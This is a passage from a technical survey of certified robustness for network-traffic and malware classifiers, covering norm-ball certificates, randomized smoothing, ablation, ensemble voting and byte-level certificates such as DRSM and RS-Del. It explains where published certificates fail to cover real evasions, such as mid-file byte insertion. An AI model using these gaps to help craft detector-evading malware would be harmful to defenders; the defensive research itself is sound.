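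Flood and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to prove rules about harmless traffic. They explain that a rule that leaves the flow's duration unbounded will probably fail, because the network may classify negative durations as malicious. The verifier then returns a counterexample that could never occur, and a person has to exclude it and restart the proof. Some of their rules needed more than 40 rounds of counterexample and correction.

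Clipping each column to its valid range removes some impossible vectors. Li treats the clipping step as part of the classifier, so the smoothing theorem still applies exactly. But clipping works column by column, so it can still leave a mean larger than the corresponding maximum. It can also distort the radius. When Flood and colleagues applied BARS, Wang and colleagues' smoothing method, to one of their networks, the noise pushed most features below 0, and clipping then removed the noise's effect. The resulting radii were well above 1 in every column, wider than the columns' whole valid range, and gave little insight into how robust the network was.

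Other vectors in the ball are valid but out of the attacker's reach, such as flows that differ only in the bytes the server sends back. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) reports that attacks that add bytes to a Windows file affect only the two byte histograms and the section features in EMBER. These fill 767 of the vector's 2,381 positions, though the file size, stored elsewhere in the vector, must also grow. A ball over the full vector also covers changes to the imported functions, which such an attack does not change.

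One-way columns make more of the ball infeasible. If an attacker can raise a count but not lower it, half the ball consists of changes the attacker cannot make. With ten such columns, only 1 part in 1,024 of the ball's volume lowers none of the counts. Volume is a crude measure of how much this matters, since a classifier may be stable over the infeasible part anyway.

Randomized smoothing also requires the classifier to handle inputs outside the ball. At σ = 0.25 over 14 columns, a typical noisy copy lies about 0.94 (0.25 × √14) from the original, twice the largest radius that 200 votes can certify. Li found that noise on columns the attacker cannot set made the smoothed classifier abstain much more often, partly because its training had not included such noise. Restricting the noise to the attacker's columns avoids this problem, but the noisy copies still contain half-set flags and contradictory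 statistics.

### Why changing the radius doesn't help

A larger radius covers more feasible changes but also more infeasible ones. Erdemir and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy problem. They trained a classifier to be stable within a circle around each point. A radius of 0.5 was large enough horizontally but left some vertical changes uncovered. A radius of 0.8 was large enough vertically, but circles around points of different classes overlapped horizontally, and the classifier got some unaltered points wrong. Allowing changes of 0.5 horizontally and 0.8 vertically solved the problem.

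Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give the general argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Suppose the distance is misaligned with the true classes around an input x, meaning that some input of another class lies closer to x than some input of the same class. Any certified radius around x then has at least one of two problems. If it is too small to reach the input of the other class, the classifier may still misclassify the more distant input of the same class. If it is large enough to reach the input of the other class, the classifier must give that input the same label as x, which is an error.

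Their experiment used handwritten digits and a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. Within that radius, they altered digits until people read them as different digits. The model agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images altered by a program and on only 12% of those altered by hand. Its predictions stayed the same, as certified, on images whose correct label had changed.

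Network traffic has the same problem. Flood and colleagues use the time since the last flow between the same two hosts as a main sign of a web-server flood, an attack that requests a page repeatedly in quick succession. If one hour of that time is scaled to the range 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 is six minutes. The ball around a flood request then contains an otherwise identical request that arrives six minutes after the previous one, which is ordinary browsing. A classifier certified to label everything in that ball "malicious" would raise a false alarm on that request.

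Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance one could copy the label of the nearest known example. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) tested a detector of roughly this type, which labels a file by its nearest neighbours in feature space. Every malicious file in the test evaded the detector when it used EMBER's features, but it withstood 93.5% of the attacks when it used a smaller set of features chosen by hand. Since a nearest-neighbour detector relies directly on distance, the result suggests that distance in EMBER's feature space is a poor guide to what an attacker can do, and that robustness depends strongly on the choice of features.

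Changing the shape of the ball helps more than changing its size. Erdemir and colleagues replaced the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω stretches some directions and shrinks others. (Pierazzi and colleagues use the same letter for an unrelated set of rules.) One version follows the correlations in the data, so features that normally rise together can move further in the same direction than in opposite directions. On a spam detector with 31 numeric features, the standard ball at ε = 0.3 certified 34.7% of 1,000 spam accounts, and the reshaped set certified 80.2% with the same trained model. The two sets cover different changes, so the higher figure does not mean that the model resists more attacks. Correlations describe how accounts normally vary, which need not match what a spammer can do.

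Wang and colleagues use per-feature noise, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid. Its shape follows the classifier's decision boundary, so it depends on where the classifier is stable, not on what the attacker can change. The ellipsoid is also symmetric and continuous, so it still includes changes the attacker can't make, such as lowering a feature that can only increase or setting a binary flag to a value between 0 and 1.

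Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose measuring a change by what it costs the attacker instead of by distance. Their example is a fraud detector that uses a payment's amount and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change, but the switch costs the fraudster a definite sum. Raising a value can cost a different amount from lowering it, and a defender needs only a lower bound on these costs. For categories, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) lists the cost of every possible switch in a matrix, whereas one-hot encoding gives every switch the same length, 1.41. Kireev and colleagues use costs to design attacks and train models, but not to derive certificates.

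### The same change in two scalings

Readers can't interpret a radius unless they know how the columns were scaled. Min-max scaling divides each column by its range in the training data, and standardisation divides it by its standard deviation. In the table, an attacker adds 400 bytes to one packet in the flow of ten 100-byte packets. The ranges and standard deviations are invented.

| Column | Change | Range | Min-max change | Standard deviation | Standardised change |
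|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total forward bytes | 400 | 10,000,000 | 0.00004 | 200,000 | 0.002 |
| Mean packet size | 40 | 1,500 | 0.027 | 300 | 0.133 |
| Largest packet | 400 | 1,500 | 0.267 | 600 | 0.667 |
| Standard deviation of packet size | 120 | 750 | 0.160 | 250 | 0.480 |
| L2 length of the whole change | | | **0.31** | | **0.83** |

A certified radius of 0.456 covers this padding under min-max scaling but not under standardisation. If only the total-bytes column changes, the radius allows a change of 4.56 million bytes under min-max scaling and 91,200 under standardisation. A single very large download in the training data would widen the column's range, so the same change in bytes would be smaller after min-max scaling.

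Standardisation makes a flag flip harder for a norm ball to cover, because it divides the flip's length of 1 by the flag's standard deviation. A flag set in a share q of the flows has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), which is at most 0.5. A flip is therefore at least 2 long, and about 10 if only 1% of flows have the flag set. Li's description of the experiments mentions standardisation, but the argument about flags codes them as 0 and 1, and the step sizes for counts come from each column's range. A radius of 1.826 is too small to reach a flag flip if flags are standardised, but large enough if they are coded as 0 and 1.

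Erdemir and colleagues add that standardised features can still have very different ranges. Similarly, Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 in an unfamiliar dataset might contain every other example or none of them.

### Is a ball certificate valid but conservative?

Defenders of norm balls usually accept that the balls contain impossible inputs. Li argues that an attacker restricted to feasible traffic cannot use the whole ball, so the certificate is still valid and the true robustness can only be greater. This is correct for feasible changes within the radius, because a classifier that gives one answer throughout the ball also gives that answer on the feasible part.

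The argument does not extend to feasible changes beyond the radius. Pierazzi and colleagues showed that loose rules are safe to certify against, but only when every feasible change satisfies them. A norm ball doesn't meet that condition because it excludes some feasible changes, even though it also allows some infeasible ones. Li's main results use radii between 0.05 and 0.15. Under the table's min-max scaling, a radius of 0.05 allows at most 75 more bytes in the largest packet, even if nothing else changes.

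Li applies the same defence to flags, arguing that the certificate understates the true robustness because an attacker within the 0.15 budget cannot move a flag by the 0.5 needed to push it past the rounding point. But the budget is part of the certificate and does not limit a real attacker, who can set a flag by sending a different packet. Li lists five TCP flags in one dataset among the features the attacker controls directly. The calculation therefore shows that flag flips lie outside the certified set, and the classifier's output after a flip remains unproved. Li leaves a fully rigorous certificate for mixed features, based on discrete noise, to future work.

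### Where a ball does fit

A norm ball works well for small, bounded changes to continuous columns that share a unit. Suppose a detector uses the nine gaps between ten packets, measured in seconds, and the sender can delay any packet by up to 5 milliseconds. Delaying a packet lengthens the gap before it and shortens the gap after it, so each gap changes by at most 0.005 in either direction. The L2 length of the change is therefore at most 0.005 × √9 = 0.015. With delays of up to 50 milliseconds, the bound is 0.15, half the radius of 0.30 certified with 190 votes out of 200 at σ = 0.25.

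Byte and packet counts can come close to this ideal if their range is large. In Li's datasets, one step of a count is at most 0.0001 after scaling, so rounding to whole numbers hardly matters. The links between columns and the size of the change still matter. A timing certificate of this kind covers network jitter and slight delays, but an attacker willing to wait several seconds between packets can make changes outside the ball. In Flood and colleagues' search, evasive flows began to appear once the attacker could change features by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

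## Smoothing for binary, categorical and mixed features

Gaussian noise turns a yes/no flag into values such as 0.4, which no real file or flow contains. Discrete noise instead flips each flag with a fixed probability, so every noisy copy still consists of zeros and ones. The smoothed classifier still takes a majority vote, but the certificate now measures an attack by the number of features changed (the L0 distance) rather than the size of the changes.

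### Sorting outcomes by likelihood ratio

The certificate still uses only the winning class's vote share p at the original input x, so it must hold for whichever base classifier with that vote share would lose the most votes when the attacker changes x to x′. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) find this classifier by sorting the possible noisy copies by their likelihood ratio, the probability of drawing a copy from x divided by the probability of drawing it from x′. Copies with a high ratio become much rarer after the change, so the worst classifier assigns the winning class to the copies with the highest ratios, down to the point in the list where their total probability under x reaches p.

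Suppose the noise flips each flag with probability 0.2, and the attacker changes one flag from 0 to 1. Only the value of that flag in the noisy copy matters:

| Flag in the copy | Probability from x | Probability from x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

If the winning class has 90% of the votes at x, then in the worst case 80 percentage points come from the first row and shrink to 20 after the change, while the other 10 come from the second row and grow to 40. The winning class still has 60% of the votes, so the certificate holds. The break-even vote share at x is p = 0.875, the solution to 0.2 + 4(p − 0.8) = 0.5.

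The noise affects the unchanged flags identically in x and x′, so they drop out of the calculation, and the required share is the same for a vector of ten flags as for one of 10,000. The table extends the example to more changes and compares it with the Gaussian formula at σ = 0.594. At that noise level, rounding each noisy flag to 0 or 1 flips it with probability 0.2.

| Flags changed | Share needed, flip probability 0.2 | Share needed, Gaussian formula | Share needed, flip probability 0.4 |
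|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 99.1% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 74.7% |

In the two middle columns, the base classifier can receive identical rounded copies. The Gaussian formula requires a larger share because it also covers classifiers that use the fractions before rounding. Lee and colleagues prove that the discrete certificate is never weaker in this situation. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, the same smoothed network's certified accuracy against three changed pixels was 53.9% with the discrete calculation and 27.2% with the Gaussian one.

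The discrete certificate can be pessimistic because it must hold for every classifier with the same vote share. Lee and colleagues tried every possible change of two pixels and found that the network was robust on 92.6% of the images, while the certificate covered 77.4%. A certificate can be tighter if it uses the structure of the base classifier. For a decision tree that uses each feature at most once, they computed the exact worst case. On molecules described by 1,024 yes/no features, it differed from the general bound by 0.36 in predicted probability after a single change.

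The method extends to categorical features by randomly replacing a value with one of the alternatives. If a protocol column has three values, and the noise keeps the true one with probability 0.6 and picks each of the others with probability 0.2, certifying a prediction against one protocol change requires a vote share above 83.3%. The order of the categories has no effect, whereas Li's numbered list of services made some switches between services count as shorter than others.

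### Separate probabilities for adding and removing

Most malware vectors with one flag per function or permission are sparse: nearly all flags are 0. Suppose a program has 50 of 10,000 flags set. Flipping each flag with probability 0.1 removes about five real features and adds about 995 false ones, which makes the original program hard for the classifier to recognise.

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, therefore use two probabilities: p₊ for turning a 0 into a 1, and p₋ for turning a 1 into a 0. A small p₊ avoids flooding the vector with false features, while a large p₋ still provides plenty of noise. The certificate has separate limits for the number of features added and the number removed. The likelihood-ratio method gives the following vote shares:

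| p₊ and p₋ | 1 removed | 5 removed | 1 added | 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 94.4% | 99.999% | 94.4% | 99.999% |
| 0.01 and 0.6 | 69.7% | 95.9% | 82.5% | 99.95% |
| 0 and 0.8 | 60.0% | 83.6% | 62.5% | Impossible |

The last row has simple formulas because its noise only removes features. If the attacker removes r features from x, copies of x and x′ can coincide only when the noise has also removed all r, which happens with probability p₋ʳ. In the worst case, as many of the winning class's votes as possible fall on copies that cannot come from x′, so the required share is 1 − p₋ʳ/2. If the attacker adds r features, the winning class may keep as little as p · p₋ʳ of the votes. At p₋ = 0.8, this is below one half once r reaches 4, even if the original vote was unanimous.

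Bojchevski and colleagues tested the method on Cora-ML, a network of research papers, by altering the papers' features. With p₊ and p₋ both at 0.1, the average certified radius was 2.03 features for both removals and additions. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, it rose to 9.99 removals and 3.38 additions. With noise that only removed features, at p₋ = 0.8, it was 18.66 removals and 2.14 additions.

For a detector in use, the much larger radius for removals is the relevant one, even though malware authors can usually add features more easily than they can remove them. The certificate is computed for the altered file and must cover the original, and getting back to the original means removing what the attacker added. Bojchevski and colleagues make the same point about networks in which an attacker has added links.

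If the detector labels a received file "benign" and certifies that answer against five removals, it would also have labeled the file "benign" with any five of its features removed. Malware that the detector would have caught before an attacker added up to five features therefore cannot get this certificate, except with the small error probability of the vote. A defender could inspect uncertified "benign" files more closely, although these might include many harmless files. To prove instead that additions will not hide known malware, the defender must use the smaller radius for additions.

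This reasoning requires that additions move each feature in only one direction. EMBER's signed import bins don't meet this condition, because adding a function can raise or lower the value of its bin.

Bojchevski and colleagues also made the calculation faster. Lee and colleagues sort up to (d + 1)² groups of outcomes for d features, which took about four days for each combination of noise level and radius on ImageNet photographs. Bojchevski and colleagues consider only the changed features, so they need at most (r + 1)² groups for r changes, or r + 1 if the features are binary. They obtained the same certified accuracies in 2.5 milliseconds, not counting the time to run the classifier on the noisy copies.

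### Hiding most of the features

Random ablation hides features instead of changing them. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k of the d features, chosen at random, in each copy of the input and hide the rest. The attacker is assumed to have changed ρ features to any values.

1. If a copy hides all ρ altered features, it looks the same whether it comes from x or x′, so the base classifier gives the same answer.
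2. The number of ways to choose k features from d is C(d, k), and C(d − ρ, k) of these choices avoid every altered feature. A copy therefore hides all of them with probability C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k).
3. The remaining copies, a share Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k), may all change their answer.
4. No class can gain or lose more than Δ of the votes. If the winning class has a share p with p − Δ > 0.5, it still wins.

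For EMBER's 2,381 features with 100 kept and five altered, the probability of hiding all five is

(2281 × 2280 × 2279 × 2278 × 2277)/(2381 × 2380 × 2379 × 2378 × 2377) ≈ 0.81.

Δ is thus about 0.19, and in a two-class problem a vote share above roughly 0.69 is enough. The number of features kept has a large effect:

| Features kept of 2,381 | Share needed for 1 altered feature | Share needed for 5 | Most altered features that any vote can certify |
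|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.8% | 54.1% | 80 |
| 100 | 54.2% | 69.3% | 16 |
| 500 | 71.0% | Impossible | 2 |

Ablation needs fewer votes than Gaussian smoothing to approach the largest certificate it can give. With 100 features kept, 200 unanimous votes give a lower confidence bound of 0.966 and certify 14 altered features, compared with 16 for an unlimited number of votes. It is difficult to make the base classifier accurate when it can use only 100 features, and a different 100 in each copy.

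The classifier also needs to distinguish hidden features from real values. In malware data, 0 is often a real value, for instance when a program imports nothing, so replacing hidden features with 0 makes absent and unknown features look the same. Levine and Feizi encode each pixel value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which no real pixel can produce. The proof holds with any fixed replacement, but a clear marker can raise the vote share. On handwritten digits, replacing hidden pixels with the average grey instead of (0, 0) lowered the median certificate from 8 pixels to 7.

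Lee and colleagues' noise gave a median certificate of only 4 pixels on the same digits. It replaces pixels with random values, so the classifier cannot tell which ones are genuine. Ablation's advantage over this noise may not carry over to sparse data, where most of the features kept are zeros. In Bojchevski and colleagues' experiment, ablation that kept a fifth of the features certified 2.01 changes on average, about the same as flipping with equal probabilities and far below the 9.99 removals certified by their own method.

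Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifier and needed to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat it, counting an abstention as a successful attack.

### Voting by models with separate features

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, replace random selection with a fixed split of the features into T disjoint groups and train a separate model on each group. Altering one feature can then change only one vote. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so the number of altered features the certificate covers is half the lead, rounded down. If a tie would go to the other class, one is subtracted from the lead before halving.

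If 25 models each get about 95 of EMBER's features and vote 22 to 3 for "malicious", the lead is 19 and the certificate covers nine altered features. Computing the certificate takes 25 model runs instead of thousands, and it has no error probability because nothing is random. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that their method is up to 3,000 times faster than random ablation. On two tabular datasets, their median certificate covered four features for Weather and three for Ames, compared with one for ablation on both. Their certificate also holds if the attacker has tampered with the same features in the training data.

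The division prevents the models from combining evidence across groups. A flow's packet count and total bytes may each look normal even though their ratio is suspicious, and no model can detect this if the two columns are in different groups. Random ablation sometimes keeps both columns, but when it keeps 100 of 2,381 features, a given pair appears together in fewer than 0.2% of the copies.

### Counting actions instead of features

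A single edit can alter more features than a 16-feature certificate covers. Appending bytes to a Windows file, for instance, can affect 767 positions in EMBER's vector, plus the file size. Even the 80-feature certificate available when 20 features are kept would not cover this edit if it altered most of those positions. In the earlier flow example, padding one packet changed four columns, so a certificate for three features would not cover it.

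The defender can instead arrange the groups so that each action affects as few of them as possible. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's proof, an attacker who arbitrarily changes every feature in a group changes at most one vote. Suppose nine models each use one of EMBER's nine feature groups. A unanimous result holds even if four votes change, so an attacker can't reverse it by appending bytes that alter only the two histograms, the section features and the general information. If the appended bytes contain readable text, they also alter the string statistics, and the fifth changed vote can reverse the result.

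Merging these five groups into one leaves five models, so a unanimous vote still holds if two of them change their votes. Appending data of any length or content can change only one vote, as long as it leaves the other four groups unchanged. No norm ball can handle this unlimited file size. However, importing a new function can change the merged group, the imports and the data directories, and therefore three votes, which is one more than the guarantee allows. Some models would also have little evidence to use, such as a model that uses only exports when a program exports nothing.

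Random ablation can hide whole groups in the same way. In the formulas, d is then the number of groups, k the number kept and ρ the number the attacker's actions affect. The certificate is sound only if the defender knows every group an action can affect, including through side effects.

### Changing numbers and categories together

Real attacks often mix continuous and discrete changes. A sender can delay packets, which alters continuous columns, and also switch ports or set a TCP flag. A Gaussian certificate for the continuous features assumes that the discrete features stay fixed, and a discrete certificate assumes that the continuous features do, so having both does not guarantee robustness to an attack that changes both at once.

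Suppose smoothing flips a binary flag with probability 0.2 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the continuous columns. Certifying the flag change alone requires a vote share of 87.5%, and certifying a continuous change of length 0.5σ alone requires 69.1%. A share of 90% is enough to certify either change by itself, but certifying both together requires 91.4%, so an attacker who makes both changes could still reverse the classifier's answer.

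That figure comes from the method of Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. They multiply the likelihood ratios of the discrete and continuous parts and sort the noisy copies by the product. Let γ(z) be the probability of drawing the discrete values z from x′ divided by the probability of drawing them from x (the inverse of the ratio in the first table), and let r be the L2 length of the continuous change. The certifier first finds the threshold t for which

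p = Σ P(z | x) · Φ(r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(ln t − ln γ(z))).

The sum runs over all possible discrete values. The worst classifier assigns the winning class to every copy whose combined ratio is below t. Its vote share after the attack is

Σ P(z | x′) · Φ(−r/(2σ) + (σ/r)(ln t − ln γ(z))).

The certificate holds if this is above one half for every discrete change within the budget. Gaussian noise makes the calculation easier because it spreads the ratios out so that exactly one threshold fits. With discrete noise alone, many copies share the same ratio, and the worst classifier may have to split a tie. With no discrete change, the result equals the Gaussian certificate of Cohen and colleagues.

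Delattre and colleagues tested the method with a linear classifier that predicts income from the Adult census dataset, which has numeric columns such as age and categorical ones such as occupation. They standardised the numeric columns. With no categorical field altered, certified accuracy was above 30% at a continuous radius of 1.9. With two altered fields, they could certify nothing beyond a radius of 0.75. At any radius, certified accuracy with one altered field can be no higher than with none and no lower than with two, since each larger budget includes the smaller one.

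They describe this experiment as a sanity check, and it used neither traffic nor malware. On flow records, the method would fix the mismatch between flags and Gaussian noise, but it would not account for the links between columns or remove the dependence on scaling.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) obtains a joint certificate for categorical and numeric features by restricting the model to an ensemble of decision stumps, which are trees that split once on a single feature. Because the stumps' contributions add up, the certifier can directly calculate the worst effect of a given number of categorical changes and combine it with a norm-ball certificate for the numeric features. The categorical features need no noise, so the classifier always receives their true values.

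### Smoothed malware detectors

CertRob is a 2024 detector for malicious PDF files by Gao and Yan. Giri and colleagues describe it as smoothing under constraints on the features. It also uses Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. CertRob is meant to cover changes to the file as well as to its feature vector. To do so, the constraints would have to permit every change an attacker can make to a PDF.

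Giri and colleagues' own detector, published in April 2026, works on Windows programs. They divide EMBER's 2,381 features into groups of about 50. To make each noisy copy of a file, they keep 80% of the groups, set the others to zero, and add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 to 10% of the remaining features. Boosted decision trees, trained on such copies, classify 50 noisy copies of each file. Giri and colleagues use the votes to calculate a lower confidence bound p and report the Gaussian radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p), which is just under 0.3 for a unanimous vote.

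The detector was tested on malware altered by PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does. Increasing amounts of artificial noise were then added to the feature vectors. The table gives recall, the share of malware detected.

| Feature groups with added noise | Ordinary classifier | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None (code mutation only) | 99.80% | 99.86% |
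| 10% | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| 20% | 91.92% | 99.78% |
| 30% | 87.92% | 99.70% |
| 40% | 84.14% | 99.60% |

Code mutation alone did not hurt the ordinary classifier, whose recall on unaltered malware was 99.77%. Most mutated files kept more than 99% similarity to the originals in feature space. Giri and colleagues conclude that mutation significantly degrades the ordinary classifier, but the drop in the table came from artificial noise. That noise resembles the noise used to train the smoothed classifier, and no attacker chose it to evade detection. The experiment therefore shows that training on corrupted vectors helps with similar corruption, but it provides little evidence about evasion.

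The paper is also inconsistent. Its method section describes 15 noisy variants per malware sample, with 20% of the groups removed and σ = 0.3, but its experimental section describes five variants, with 10% removed and σ = 0.15. For noise on 40% of the groups, the text gives recalls of 86.97% and 99.62%, which match the results for unmutated files rather than those in the table above.

More seriously, the Gaussian radius does not follow from the noise Giri and colleagues use, a problem they do not discuss. Cohen and colleagues' proof requires Gaussian noise on every feature the attacker can change, so that the distributions of noisy copies around x and x′ overlap. Here, a given feature stays in a copy with probability 0.8 and, if it stays, receives no noise with probability 0.9, so it is unchanged in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the copies.

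Suppose an attacker changes one feature from 0.500 to 0.501, and the base classifier labels a file "benign" if that feature is exactly 0.501 and "malicious" otherwise. In copies of the original file, the feature is 0.500, zero or a random noisy value that has no chance of being exactly 0.501, so every vote is "malicious". In 72% of the copies of the altered file, the feature is exactly 0.501, so the smoothed classifier outputs "benign". The same construction works for a change of any size, so the vote shares alone cannot rule out a flip after even the tiniest change, no matter how many votes are taken.

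The trained trees probably do not behave like this artificial classifier. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of its thresholds, so many tiny changes have no effect. But proving this requires examining the trees, and the published radius is calculated only from their votes.

The random-ablation theorem cannot support the certificate either. With 80% of the groups kept, an altered group is visible in about 80% of the copies, so Δ is 0.8 and even a unanimous vote is not enough. Keeping fewer groups, such as ten of 48, would make the theorem usable, but the trees would have to recognise malware from about a fifth of its features. With ten groups kept, certifying against one altered group requires a vote share of 70.8%, and certifying against two requires 87.7%. Fifty unanimous votes give an exact lower bound of 87.1%, which is enough to certify arbitrary changes to one group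 but just short of enough for two.

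## Certificates for the bytes of an executable file

Certifying robustness to changes in the file itself, rather than in its features, requires a sensible measure of edits to a byte sequence.

### Hamming distance and edit distance

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del* that a norm ball around a sequence of bytes includes fractional values, which no file can store. Hamming distance, the L0 count of changed positions, avoids fractions but works only for sequences of equal length. It can also count a single insertion as thousands of changes. If an attacker inserts one byte at the start of a file of 10,000 random bytes and drops the last byte to keep the length, every remaining byte moves by one position. Each position has only a 1 in 256 chance of keeping its old value, so about 9,961 positions change. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number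 of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into the other, which in this case is 2.

Edit distance, by contrast, overstates the effort of adding large blocks. Appending a megabyte of data counts as about a million edits, although it takes the attacker almost no effort.

### Window ablation

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024, first released in March 2023) limits the size of one altered block instead of the number of edits. It divides MalConv's 2 MB input into n windows of equal length, classifies each separately and takes a majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. As in Hammoudeh and Lowd's voting scheme, the certificate has no error probability, and each reversed vote reduces the lead by two.

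If each window holds w bytes, an altered block of p bytes can reach at most

Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1

windows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and the extra 1 allows for a block that straddles a boundary. A "malicious" verdict therefore holds if its lead is at least 2Δ.

With eight windows of 256 KB, a block of up to 256 KB overlaps at most two of them, so it can change at most two votes. A 6 to 2 vote for "malicious" can fall to 4 to 4, which still counts as malicious. A 5 to 3 vote can become 3 to 5, so it gets no certificate.

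Saha and colleagues took a MalConv model trained on EMBER's files and retrained it on newer programs. They tested it on PACE, their own collection of about 15,500 harmless and 15,500 malicious programs from 2022. The unmodified MalConv was 98.61% accurate.

| Windows | Largest block that reaches only two windows | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy against that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.20% |
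| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.30% | 49.17% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% |

Certified accuracy rises with the number of windows, but each row covers a smaller block than the row above. Short files probably explain much of the gap between the two accuracies. Saha and colleagues disregard windows that contain only padding, and a lead of four requires at least four votes, so with four windows, only a program longer than 1.5 MB can have enough votes.

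They aim to cover attacks that insert bytes, but the formula for Δ assumes that all other bytes stay in place. Inserting one byte near the start pushes a byte across every later boundary and can change every vote. The certificate therefore covers overwriting and appending, but not insertion into the middle of a file.

Saha and colleagues also ran nine published attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. An attack that appends optimised bytes evaded MalConv on 82.5% of the files, but evaded the four-window version on only 10% and the eight-window version on 7%. Another attack, which enlarges the header and so shifts the rest of the file, succeeded on 98% of the files against MalConv and on 1% to 72% against the windowed versions. None of the attacks was designed to alter every window, which Saha and colleagues describe as challenging but feasible.

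### Smaller chunks and aligned sections

Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, use much smaller chunks, of 512 to 4,096 bytes. To limit the shifting caused by inserted data, they pad the headers and each section with zero bytes to a whole number of chunks before dividing the file. An attacker can then insert data between two sections or at the end of one without changing the chunks of the other sections. The certificate does not cover insertions into the middle of a section, which still shift the rest of that section.

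Suppose a file of 100,000 bytes is divided into 196 chunks of 512 bytes, ignoring the extra zeros, and the vote is 150 to 46 for "malicious". The lead is 104, so the verdict holds even if 52 votes are reversed. Overwriting a single block of up to 26,112 bytes (51 × 512) affects at most 52 chunks. But an attacker who changes one byte in each of 53 chunks might reverse 53 votes, making the result 97 to 99. The certificate therefore covers changes to about a quarter of the file if they are contiguous, but to only 52 bytes if they are scattered.

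Appended data mostly adds new votes instead of reversing old ones, and a new vote reduces the lead by only one. Gibert and colleagues therefore require a lead of Δ instead of 2Δ for insertions. This is one vote too few when the data also fills up a partly empty chunk. Suppose the vote is 10 to 8 for "malicious", and the last chunk, which voted "malicious", is one byte short of full. Appending 512 bytes alters that chunk and creates one more, so Δ is 2 and the lead of 2 meets the condition. If both chunks then vote "benign", the result is 9 to 10. A lead of Δ + 1 is enough for appended data. In the larger example, this condition covers up to 52,224 appended bytes.

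An attacker who adds a new section must also edit the header's list of sections. That edit can reverse additional votes that the condition doesn't count. With hundreds of chunks per file, counting these votes should change the published percentages only slightly.

Gibert and colleagues tested the method on files of up to 1 MB from BODMAS, a collection of programs from 2019 and 2020. They trained on older files and tested on the newest. With 512-byte chunks, MalConv's accuracy fell only from 96.96% to 96.06%. The table gives its certified accuracy.

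| Size of change, as a share of the file | Overwritten block | Inserted data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 80% | 0% | 65.08% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from majority voting. Overwriting half of a file's chunks, or adding as many chunks as it already has, can reverse even a unanimous vote. Larger chunks make the certificate weaker for short files. A 10,000-byte program split into 4,096-byte chunks has only three, and a block that straddles a boundary can reverse two of the three votes.

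### Random deletion

Huang and colleagues' method, RS-Del, certifies against scattered edits. It makes each noisy copy of a file by deleting every byte independently with probability d and joining the rest. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes of a file whose winning class originally had a vote share of p.

1. Delete the same positions from the original and the altered file.
2. If the deletions remove all r altered bytes, the remaining sequences are identical, so the base classifier gives both the same label. This happens with probability dʳ.
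3. In all other copies, a share of 1 − dʳ, the winning class may lose every vote it had.
4. The winning class therefore keeps a share of at least p − 1 + dʳ. The certificate holds if this is at least one half.

At d = 0.995 and r = 128, the overlap dʳ is about 0.526, so the vote share must be at least 1.5 − 0.526, or about 0.974. Huang and colleagues' theorem for edit distance gives the same lower limit, p − 1 + dʳ. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

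r = ⌊ln(1.5 − p)/ln d⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

An attacker's insertions and deletions are easier to certify against than substitutions. The formulas are the same as for noise that only removes features, with bytes in place of features. At d = 0.995, certifying against an attack that deletes 128 bytes requires a share of 73.7%, and certifying against one that inserts 128 bytes requires 95.0%. Because substitutions are the worst case, the theorem's single radius covers any mixture of the three kinds of edit, so noise that only deletes bytes can protect against all of them.

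The guarantee may be weaker than necessary because the two sets of copies can overlap by more than dʳ. This happens when different deletions leave the same sequence, for instance by removing different bytes from a run of zeros. Certificates for fixed-length vectors sort the copies by likelihood ratio, but Huang and colleagues could not do this because finding all the deletions that leave the same sequence would take too much computation.

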